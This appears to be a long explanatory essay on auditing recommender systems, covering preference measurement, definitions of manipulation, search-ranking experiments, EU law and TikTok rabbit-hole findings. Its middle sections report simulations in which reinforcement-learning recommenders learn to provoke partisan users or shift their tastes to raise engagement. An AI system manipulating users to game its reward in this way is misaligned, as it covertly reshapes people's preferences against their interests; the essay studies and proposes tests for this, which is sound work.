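People may give flattering answers about what they want, such as saying they want serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they *actually* and *ideally* wanted to read different news articles. The researchers trained models to predict both answers, then gave 6,488 new participants a recommendation based on one of the two predictions or chosen at random.

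Among the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions pointed to different articles, 52% chose to read the article predicted to match what they actually wanted, compared with 40% for the one predicted to match what they ideally wanted. Readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more, rating them 4.02 out of 7 compared with 3.52 for the "ideal" ones. But they felt better off after reading the "ideal" articles (3.91 compared with 3.20) and were more inclined to use the service again. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model a story about a paternity scandal.

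Both articles gave people something they wanted, so neither clicks nor endorsements fully describe users' interests. The ratings may also share a bias, because someone who thinks a sensible person should want finance tips may also think a sensible person should feel better off after reading them. A longer trial could check whether people who get the "ideal" recommendations actually come back more often or manage their money better.

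People may also want something different from a whole feed than from each post in it. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged feeds partly by their balance of perspectives, and had to trade trustworthiness against relevance. A user could say they want each of ten angry posts and still not want a feed made up of them. Adding up ratings of single posts, as Milli and colleagues did, would not measure this difference.

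One alternative is to let users choose the values behind the ranking. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that reorders people's X feeds using Schwartz's 19 values. One experiment, with 141 people, set the weight of each value from a questionnaire, and another, with 250, let users set the weights with sliders. Participants then had to tell the reordered feed from X's own. They succeeded 72.6% of the time when they had adjusted one value and 61.5% when they had adjusted several, compared with 50% by guessing. These results show that the controls visibly change the feed, but not that people would be happier with it after a month.

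The order of posts in these feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms fundamentally fail to reflect users' desired values. A ranker that ignored these values, or noisy labels, would also produce a tau near zero, so the result doesn't show that X's ranking opposes those values.

Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out the effects on everyone else. Someone may want a feed full of attacks on a neighbouring ethnic group, even after careful thought, and an audit based on that person's satisfaction would rate the feed highly. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed showing people only content that matches their values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he also speculated that many people want variety. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that this worry applies to ordinary users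 too, because the feed that best matched their wishes contained about as many attacks on their opponents as Twitter's did.

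## What makes a recommendation manipulative

Auditors who compare a feed with what users say they want assume that the feed hasn't shaped those wants. But if a year of recommendations makes someone angrier about politics, that person may sincerely want the angry posts they are then shown. Many people would call that manipulation, but the word covers several different complaints that need different evidence.

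### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about why they made the choice. Some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as the urge to do what others are doing. Others are personal, and platforms collect data that can reveal them, such as signs that a teenager feels insecure.

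Suppose a company wants people to keep watching its video app at midnight. It has several options:

- It could persuade them by giving a reason they can weigh, such as that the next video answers a question they searched for.
- It could coerce them by leaving only one reasonable choice. A student who will lose access to a compulsory lecture at 1 a.m. has to watch it now.
- It could deceive them with a false notice that a video is about to disappear. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation.
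- It could manipulate them without any falsehood, by working out who can't bear to leave a series unfinished and starting those people on a 12-part one at 11:30.
- It could offer silly prank videos. These may be in bad taste, but viewers can see what they are and why they are watching.

Manipulation in this sense can be justified. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, because the placement works best on people who don't notice it. But they accept that the benefit may outweigh the harm.

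Guilt trips are a problem for defining manipulation as hidden influence, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly guilt-trips another person has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That reply isn't fully convincing, because people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. An app that sends the message "your friends miss you" hides very little, so an audit that tested only for covertness would pass it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes another part of Susser and colleagues' account, the claim that manipulation takes away a person's autonomy. It argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who says online manipulation reduces autonomy must provide evidence.

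People also speak of manipulating a ranking, which is a different problem. The organisers of the TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, for example, exploited the recommender to reach voters. An auditor investigating this would look for coordinated accounts, whereas an auditor who suspects the recommender itself would look at what its designers reward and how it affects users. The two problems are connected because platforms often cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep their systems secret, which makes it harder to check whether the systems manipulate anyone.

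### A recommender that nobody designed to manipulate

Intent is harder to identify in a ranking formula than in an advertising agency. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four conditions that a definition for AI systems might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. One of its examples is a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so much time. A recommender could do this even if its engineers never thought of it and only told the system to maximise viewing over a month.

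A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Starting people on long series increases viewing, so a recommender rewarded for viewing has an incentive to do it. It may still never learn to, for instance because it has too little data. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 appears to contain no such incentive, since it scores each post only on the predicted reactions to that post. But engineers also retrain and adjust such systems, and if they keep whichever version gets the most use over several months, they may select one that changes its users.

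A system has intent, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that having intent in this sense doesn't imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers. One possible test is whether the system would change its behaviour if that behaviour had different effects. For example, a recommender would pass if it would stop promoting long series once they no longer held people's attention. This test is easy to pass, because any ranker that engineers regularly retrain on viewing data would eventually adapt. But a definition of manipulation that didn't require intent would cover a system that promoted one series by chance while trying out different recommendations.

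Viewers of the series know that the app recommends videos, but probably not that it picks series because they are hard to abandon. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to how much a person must be unaware of for a recommendation to count as covert. If not understanding the ranker were enough, nearly every recommendation would be covert.

Whether the recommendations cause harm depends on the viewer, since some will enjoy all 12 episodes and others will regret the lost sleep. Harm should still be a condition for manipulation. If all intentional influence counted as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, a program that chooses maths exercises for a student would be manipulative, even though it is meant to change what the student believes.

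### Provoking users to make them predictable

A recommendation system rewarded for engagement over a long period can increase its reward by changing a user's tastes so that the user becomes easier to predict or please. Training only for the next click does not reward a ranker for planning such changes. Researchers worry most about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps.

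*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this "user tampering" and demonstrates it in a simulation. The recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and got one point per click. Each user had a fixed starting probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user started with a probability of 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two.

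The researchers also built in a rule based on studies of polarisation. When a left-wing user received a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts tended to rise, up to a maximum of 0.75. The same applied in reverse to right-wing users. The researchers didn't give the recommender this rule, and its only data were how often it had recommended each source and how often the user had clicked.

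A rough calculation shows how provoking a user can increase clicks. Assume that each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth. Thirty left-wing posts alone would get about 12 clicks. If seven right-wing posts came first, they would get fewer than one click in total, but they would raise the probability to its maximum, and the 23 left-wing posts that followed would get about 17. The total would be about 18 clicks, 50% more than from left-wing posts alone.

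The recommender learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to provoke the centrist user, on whom provocation had no effect. It also used the strategy on four simulated users it hadn't been trained on.

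The simulation shows that a standard learning method can arrive at such a strategy even if no one intends it to. It doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms, because the researchers designed it to reward provocation. A simpler recommender, which chose the first ten posts at random and then stuck to the most-clicked source, earned about as much reward. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful strategy was unnecessary, but about a third of the random posts would also have provoked a partisan user.

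Their formal definition is useful for auditors. Let π be the strategy that a recommender has learned, and π′ the strategy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later tastes. The recommender exploits user tampering if

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

in at least one situation s. This detects strategic influence of any kind, including some that users might welcome. A music service that played easy jazz first, because listeners then came to enjoy harder jazz, would also meet the definition.

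### Estimating how a recommender changes tastes

Ideally, a company would find out how a new recommender changes people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what simulated users were offered and chose, teaching it to infer the users' tastes and how these changed. The model can then simulate a user's choice from a new recommender's list, add it to the user's history, and repeat these steps to predict where the user's tastes will end up.

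The next step is to compare those tastes with ones that nobody would find suspicious, which the researchers call "safe". The measure is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

Here xₜ describes the item the user chose at step t, uₜ describes the user's tastes at that step, and their product is high when the item suits those tastes. E is the average over users. If a political video scores 0.9 with someone's current tastes and would have scored 0.2 with their safe tastes, it adds 0.7 to D. A cookery video that scores 0.5 with both adds nothing.

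Carroll and colleagues tried two versions of safe tastes. One was the user's initial tastes. The other was the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call "natural". They then compared recommenders by total engagement, scored with each set of tastes:

| Recommender | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
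| Rewarded for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded for the long run, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

D, measured against natural tastes, is 3.70 for the first recommender, 8.58 for the second and 0.71 for the third. The long-run system got the most engagement by changing users so that they enjoyed things they would otherwise have disliked. Even the short-sighted system changed users considerably, so looking only one step ahead does not guarantee that a system won't influence them.

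The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss the researchers understate by calling it slight. They also judged the penalised system on the same three scores they had trained it to increase, so good results were to be expected. When they scored the recommenders with the learned model instead of the users' true tastes, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised system's combined score was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, so an auditor relying on the learned model would have underestimated the problem.

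All the users were simulated, and the researchers gave them tastes that a system optimizing for the long run could benefit from changing. Real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, which this simulation mostly left out. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for what is natural, because if most of the available videos are outrageous, a random feed will change people too.

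### Why a change in tastes isn't enough

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X and the YouTube experiment with background news videos showed that deployed recommenders can change what people think and watch. Neither tested, though, whether the recommender had learned to change people because doing so was profitable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it plausible that platforms have already learned simple forms of manipulation, because companies have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts. But a ranker that predicts clicks would promote such posts even if it didn't account for how they would change the user.

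A more direct test would randomly assign users to two recommenders trained on the same data, one rewarded for what users do in the next session and the other for what they do over the next six months. If the theory is right, users of the second should become easier to predict, or their tastes should move towards whatever is easiest to supply.

Tastes also change through learning, ageing and events. Suppose 30% of a platform's 18-year-olds enjoy political videos, and two years later 45% of the same people do. In a randomly chosen group given a chronological feed instead, the figure rises from 30% to 41%. This means 11 of the 15 points would have come without the recommender, so its effect is 4 points. Some of the people whose tastes it changed may have watched good reporting, understood an issue for the first time and been glad of it. The comparison shows that the recommender influenced them,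 but not that it manipulated them.

### The search-ranking experiments

The best-known experiments on manipulation by a ranking concern search engines. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values on X) and Ronald Robertson published five of them, in a paper that Epstein (2023) later reprinted in testimony to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. Participants said which candidate they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine that favoured one of them, and then answered again. The main measure was "vote manipulation power" (VMP), the percentage rise in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate:

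VMP = (votes after − votes before) / votes before × 100%

In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans choosing between candidates in a past Australian election, biased rankings increased the number who said they would vote for the favored candidate by 37.1%. Only 8.6% of those who saw biased rankings noticed the bias. Among 2,150 undecided voters in India's 2014 election, who knew the candidates well, the increase was 10.6%.

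Vote manipulation power (VMP) is a relative measure and sounds larger than the change it describes. In India, 728 people chose the favoured candidate before searching and 805 did afterwards, a rise of 3.6 percentage points in the whole sample. Epstein and Robertson also report a VMP of 19.8% for India, but they reached it by removing the 56 people who reacted against the bias, which makes the effect look larger. The 80% figure that Epstein often cites comes from moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups the researchers examined.

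They estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could control in a two-person race as

W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters who are online and u is the share of those who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 25%, W is 2%. With the Indian VMP it would be about 0.8%. This assumes that every undecided voter online sees the biased results and that the shift lasts until election day, but the experiments measured it straight after the search.

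Later experiments have found the same basic effect. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election and found a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 39.0%. A banner warning that the results favoured one candidate reduced it to 22.1%, and labels on individual results reduced it to 13.8%. Alternating between results for each candidate eliminated the effect. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found shifts of 17.8% to 30.9% on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality. The experiments excluded people with strong views, and at least two of the three date from 2016.

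It is less clear why the effect occurs. People may give more weight to whatever ranks highest, or they may read only the top few results, which in these experiments all took one side. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, separated the two explanations by giving 364 people ten results on a debated topic, five on each side. In the most biased version, all the results for one side came first. About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the order of the results had no detectable effect on how much opinions changed.

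This is compatible with the earlier findings. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the search results and opened lower-ranked ones more often than searchers usually do, so most had a chance to see both sides. The study was also designed to detect only moderate or large effects. Its findings suggest that a biased ranking works mainly by affecting which side people read. An auditor should therefore measure the balance of the results people open, as well as the order of the list.

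By Susser and colleagues' definition, the experimenters probably manipulated their participants. They biased the results on purpose, most people in the American and Indian experiments didn't notice, and the method exploited people's trust in search rankings. The experiments don't show that a real search engine has done the same. At the time of the Indian experiment, Robert Epstein had no evidence that any search engine had deliberately used its rankings this way, according to the Benton Institute's *Research in India suggests Google search results can influence an election*.

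### How to test each condition

The warnings in the British experiment suggest a test for covertness. If an influence shrinks when people learn about it, part of it depended on their not knowing. Researchers are now trying a similar approach with chatbots in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which measures whether disclosing manipulative tactics reduces changes in belief. The other conditions need different evidence:

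| Condition | Possible test | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Read what the company rewards in training, over what period, and how it chooses between versions | The system may not act on the incentive |
| Intent | Retrain a copy in a simulation where recommendations can't change tastes, and compare its choices | Requires the training system and realistic simulated users |
| Covertness | Tell a random half of users how the recommender is influencing them, and see whether the effect shrinks | People may react to the warning itself |
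| Harm | Compare users with a randomly chosen group without the recommender, and ask both groups which changes they welcome | People disagree about which changes are bad |

Asking people directly whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes. Epstein and Li therefore asked participants only whether anything had bothered them. In their experiment on artificial intelligence, 38.2% of those who saw biased results noticed the bias, so the influence was covert for only some of them.

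Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they would like to change (for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month) and asking afterwards whether they approve of what happened. The earlier answers are more useful, because a recommender that changes someone's tastes may also change what that person approves of.

Outsiders can't see what a company's recommender is rewarded for, but they could use test accounts to look for the pattern in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. The test would use two groups of accounts that never click on opposing posts. One group would react to those posts by liking more posts from its own side, and the other would not react. A recommender may show both groups some opposing posts at first to learn their tastes, but if it keeps showing them only to the accounts that react, that would be hard to explain by simple click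 prediction. The test wouldn't work with accounts that reply angrily to opposing posts, because a ranker that rewards replies could show them more of those posts for that reason alone.

### What EU law forbids

The EU's AI Act is one of two European laws that address manipulation directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that all these conditions must hold at once. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

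The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when a recommender learns a manipulative technique by itself. But the article also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI system's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects that the company should have foreseen. If foreseeable effects count, published simulations of user tampering make it harder for a company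 to claim that the tampering was unforeseeable.

The requirement of significant harm may be a bigger obstacle. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that feeds manipulate people into staying when they don't want to, and that small harms, such as laundry left undone one evening, can add up to years of lost time. A regulator would have to show that the accumulated harm was significant and that the technique caused it. Proving this is also the central problem in cases about compulsive use.

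Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has no such threshold. It bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It allows the Commission to issue guidance on three practices in particular: giving some options more prominence than others, repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice they've already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. The article doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

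These examples concern buttons, pop-ups and menus, and an auditor can check them by trying to cancel a subscription or turn off a setting. It is less clear whether the article covers the order of posts in a feed. The words "organise or operate" could include it, but a regulator would still need to show that the ranking impairs users' decisions, and a platform could answer that a recommender is meant to choose an order. A regulator would have a much easier case against a feed that kept returning to personalised ranking after the user had switched it off.

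## Repeated harmful content and compulsive use

One video about loneliness is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a teenager can see hundreds in a week. Critics of TikTok say its For You feed shows unhappy users more and more videos of this kind, which they call a rabbit hole, and that the app keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. The European Commission formally made both accusations in 2026.

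### How to measure a rabbit hole

An auditor can split an account's recommendations into blocks of, say, 100 videos and calculate a topic's share of each block. The account follows one rule throughout, such as watching every sad video to the end and skipping everything else after two seconds. A control account starts at the same time and place but skips sad videos too. If s_b is the topic's share in block b for the first account, and c_b is its share for the control, then the growth over B blocks is

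G = (s_B − s₁) − (c_B − c₁)

Suppose the share of sad videos rises from 5% to 40% for the first account, and from 5% to 8% for the control account because a celebrity has died. G is then 35 − 3 = 32 percentage points. A real audit needs several accounts of each kind to allow for noise.

The feed of someone who watches a lot of cooking videos would also have a large G. G measures concentration, and whether that concentration is harmful depends on the topic. To find out if a recommender promotes sad videos more strongly than others, the auditor can apply the same rule to cooking videos and compare the two results.

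It also matters whether users can reduce the number of sad videos they are shown. An auditor can test this by having the account start skipping them, as Kaplan and colleagues did with cooking videos, and counting how many recommendations it takes for the share of sad videos to fall to the control's level.

Testing the "not interested" button takes more care, because people may press it and still watch the next sad video. The auditor needs some accounts that press the button and keep watching, some that press it and skip, and matching accounts that never press it. If sad videos make up 40% of the feed for accounts that only watch and 36% for those that also press the button, then pressing it does little to offset the effect of viewing time. The test should run for many blocks, since the button's effect may wear off.

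### Concentration, extremity and time

People often use "rabbit hole" for three different changes:

| What grows | How to measure it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | The topic's share of successive blocks | Sad songs go from 5% to 40% of a feed |
| Extremity | Severity ratings by people who don't know when each video appeared | Diet videos stay at 10% of a feed but move from recipes to week-long fasts |
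| Time spent | Minutes a day, sessions a day, use at night | Someone watches three hours of varied comedy instead of one |

People who spend more time watching see more harmful videos, even if the share of harmful videos stays the same. If a fifth of the videos are sad, someone who watches 100 a day sees 20 sad ones, and someone who watches 400 sees 80.

AlgorithmWatch recounts that Der Spiegel revealed internal TikTok documents in 2021. According to those documents, the feed held back some videos that users would have found interesting, and the frustration made the app more addictive. If that is right, a platform that varies its feed to prevent rabbit holes could also keep people scrolling for longer.

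### Accounts that pose as vulnerable users

The Wall Street Journal made this kind of audit famous in July 2021. Its bots lingered on TikTok videos about an assigned interest, and TikTok soon showed them far more videos about it. Later summaries differ on the details. AlgorithmWatch reports that there were hundreds of bots and that one was shown a flood of depressing videos in under 30 minutes. *The Headline Shook Me*, a blog post that reprints a 2026 Bloomberg article, reports more than 100 bots and says that after about 36 minutes, 93% of one bot's feed was about sad topics.

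When Finnish researchers repeated the experiment in December 2021, they found no rabbit hole. TikTok announced that month that it was testing ways to break up clusters of similar videos, so the feed may have changed. Differences in location or bot behaviour could also explain the result.

One bot account is enough to show that a feed can lead to a rabbit hole, but estimating how often this happens takes many accounts. If none of eight accounts falls into one, the true rate for accounts of that kind could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. When none of n accounts does, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

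Amnesty International has run similar tests. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two large Amnesty studies, from 2023 and 2025, which found that TikTok's For You feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into depressive and suicidal content. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had made teenagers' depression and self-harm worse, which is evidence that bots can't supply. But Amnesty heard from people who had already been affected, so their accounts don't show how common the problem is.

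*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found no difference in harmful content between youth and adult accounts on TikTok. TikTok does treat minors differently in advertising, where EU law bans ads based on profiling them. KInIT found that TikTok appeared to respect the ban for formal ads, which are bought through its own system. But influencers' promotions and undisclosed ads matched minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal ads matched adults' interests, though the exact multiple is uncertain because the study used only eight accounts. TikTok's apparent compliance on formal ads suggests that it can limit personalisation for minors when the law specifies what to limit.

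### Polarising topics in 2025 and 2026

Pecher and colleagues measured concentration on TikTok over a longer period, using 68 accounts with US internet addresses. The researchers posed as 18-to-24-year-olds interested in US politics, vaccination, climate change or the idea that the earth is flat. Each account first searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that supported the account's side. It then spent up to an hour a day on the For You feed, usually for 15 days. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify videos that matched the account's interests, and the account skipped the rest after a second or two. They calculated shares for each half-hour block.

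In September 2025, 32 of the accounts started with both cooking and a polarising topic. Videos on either subject soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Another 32 started with only the polarising topic and watched cooking videos if any appeared. Their results varied widely:

| Topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on the topic in 15 days | What happened |
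| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none appeared |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few at first, then cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first, and cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Rose within a day to 60–80% of the feed and mostly stayed there |

Politics was the only topic that stayed concentrated in the feed, and its share levelled off quickly. That share fell to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days, so an auditor who sampled only those periods would have missed the concentration.

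Pecher and colleagues interpret the other results as a neutralising effect, in which TikTok moves users towards safer videos. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain it, because vaccination hashtags are about as popular as political ones. The accounts that had watched vaccine misinformation got an average of only two videos about vaccines in 15 days. But every account also liked and bookmarked cooking videos, so TikTok had an easy alternative to recommend, which it wouldn't have for a depressed teenager who lingers only on sad videos. The audit didn't test sadness or dieting, and TikTok may handle those topics differently.

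The audit found little sign of feeds becoming more one-sided over time. The exception was a group of four accounts that watched both sides of US politics in January 2026. Left-leaning videos made up roughly 85% of their political recommendations at the start and 90% at the end. The researchers suggest that news events may explain the increase.

Some of the reported p-values are as low as 10⁻³⁵, but with four accounts on each side of a comparison, the test can't produce a p-value below about 0.03. The researchers must have treated many readings from the same accounts as independent. The difference between 5,117 videos and 6 is convincing without a test, but the small shift in the last group is not.

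### Compulsive use and the February finding

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, breaches the Digital Services Act. The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

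The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to switch off infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender. It considers the current reminders too easy to dismiss and says parental controls require time and skill from parents. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

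Use is compulsive when people carry on against their own intentions, and neither of the Commission's indicators measures that directly. A nurse on a late shift, for example, may be happy to watch at 2 a.m. Comparisons between apps can also mislead. Verfassungsblog reports an EU spokesperson's claim that 13-to-18-year-olds use TikTok far more than any other platform after midnight, but that could be true simply because TikTok is popular with them. Suppose teenagers spend 100 million hours a month on one app, 5 million of them after midnight, and 20 million hours on another, 2 million of them after midnight. The first app has more night-time use, but that is 5% of its total use, compared with 10% for the second.

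A better indicator would compare what people intend with what they do, for instance how often people who set a one-hour limit dismiss the reminder and keep watching. Only the platform has that data for all its users. In an experiment, a random half of users could get a feed that stops after an hour, and both groups could report a month later whether they are happy with how much they watched.

### The November finding on rabbit holes

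The second finding came on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of rabbit holes. It was most concerned about minors and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

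Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and also obtained internal documents and data. They concluded that:

- TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, doesn't reduce repetition enough.
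- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- The "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation, which is that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's choice.

These are the right things to test, but outsiders can't yet judge how well the Commission tested them. Officials are keeping the methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. The number of videos also means little without the number of accounts, because three heavy users could see 20,000 videos in a fortnight.

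TikTok's own evidence is weak too. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok accepts that "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so the number of removals isn't evidence of whether dispersion works. TikTok also measured how many people used its controls, but not whether the controls changed their feeds.

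The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Both findings were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover.

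### The safety feature TikTok held back

Much of what the public knows about TikTok's internal research comes from lawsuits. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that documents from an investigation by 14 state attorneys general showed that the company's own research supported many concerns about child safety. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on another document, under court seal, that describes an experiment on about 15 million people.

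By early 2022 TikTok had changed its algorithm for 90% of its US users to try to break up runs of harmful content. It withheld the change from a random 10% so that it could measure the effects. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* (2026) reports that the test ran for up to a year.

TikTok's algorithm put Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, in the control group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. TikTok staff reviewed his account in March 2023, after a journalist's enquiry, and wrote that the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design". Of the 7,563 videos he received in his last two weeks, 73% had themes such as sadness, breakups and mental-health struggles but followed TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke the rules.

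The purpose of the test is in dispute. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document as describing a balance between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users. In a letter published by the US Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accuse TikTok of "trying to put the price tag on safety". TikTok says the test was a routine check on whether safety changes worked, though one experiment can serve both purposes.

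The claims that the feed caused the teenager's death and that the safeguard would have prevented it are only allegations. In 2023 TikTok told Congress it did not believe that using the platform had caused anyone to die by suicide. A judge dismissed his parents' lawsuit, ruling that Section 230 protects TikTok, and their appeal is pending. The teenager's history alone can't settle the question, because nobody knows what would have happened to him with the safeguard on. The Commission's findings could also weaken the critics' case, because if TikTok's dispersion methods work as badly as the Commission says, withholding an early version may have made little difference. However, the Commission examined a later version in Europe, so the two could differ.

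The group results would be far more informative. Because TikTok assigned people at random, comparing the two groups would show how much the safeguard reduced repetition and whether it also reduced use. The senators asked for the full results by 1 September, but Blumenthal was still demanding answers the day after the deadline, according to *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026).

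A former leader on TikTok's safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that this one was too large and should have excluded minors. The document recommended a control group below 1% and a limit of seven days. A much smaller group would have been enough to measure exposure. If one user in 100 had a feed full of sad videos, a group of 1.5 million people would give an estimate of that share accurate to within about 0.02 percentage points. But a seven-day test would miss any harm that takes months to build up, which is a good reason to run a longer study with adults who consent, though not to enrol children without telling them.

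### Do distressed people look for it themselves?

People who feel low often look for sad songs or for others who feel the same way. A depressed person's feed would therefore contain many sad videos even if the recommender did no harm. In its risk assessment, quoted by Isola, TikTok makes a similar argument about adults, attributing risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform".

The objection can't be the whole explanation, because the Wall Street Journal's bots had no moods. They only followed a rule about which videos to linger on, yet one ended up with a feed of almost entirely sad videos. Real people also watch other things and change their minds, though, so their feeds may not narrow as far.

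The sealed document, as Bloomberg describes it, contains evidence for both sides. Many of the teenager's searches were for sport and comedy, but he also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, which probably prompted the algorithm to send him more. Towards the end, he was himself searching for posts about suicide. The feed may have deepened his distress, or his distress may have driven both his searches and his viewing.

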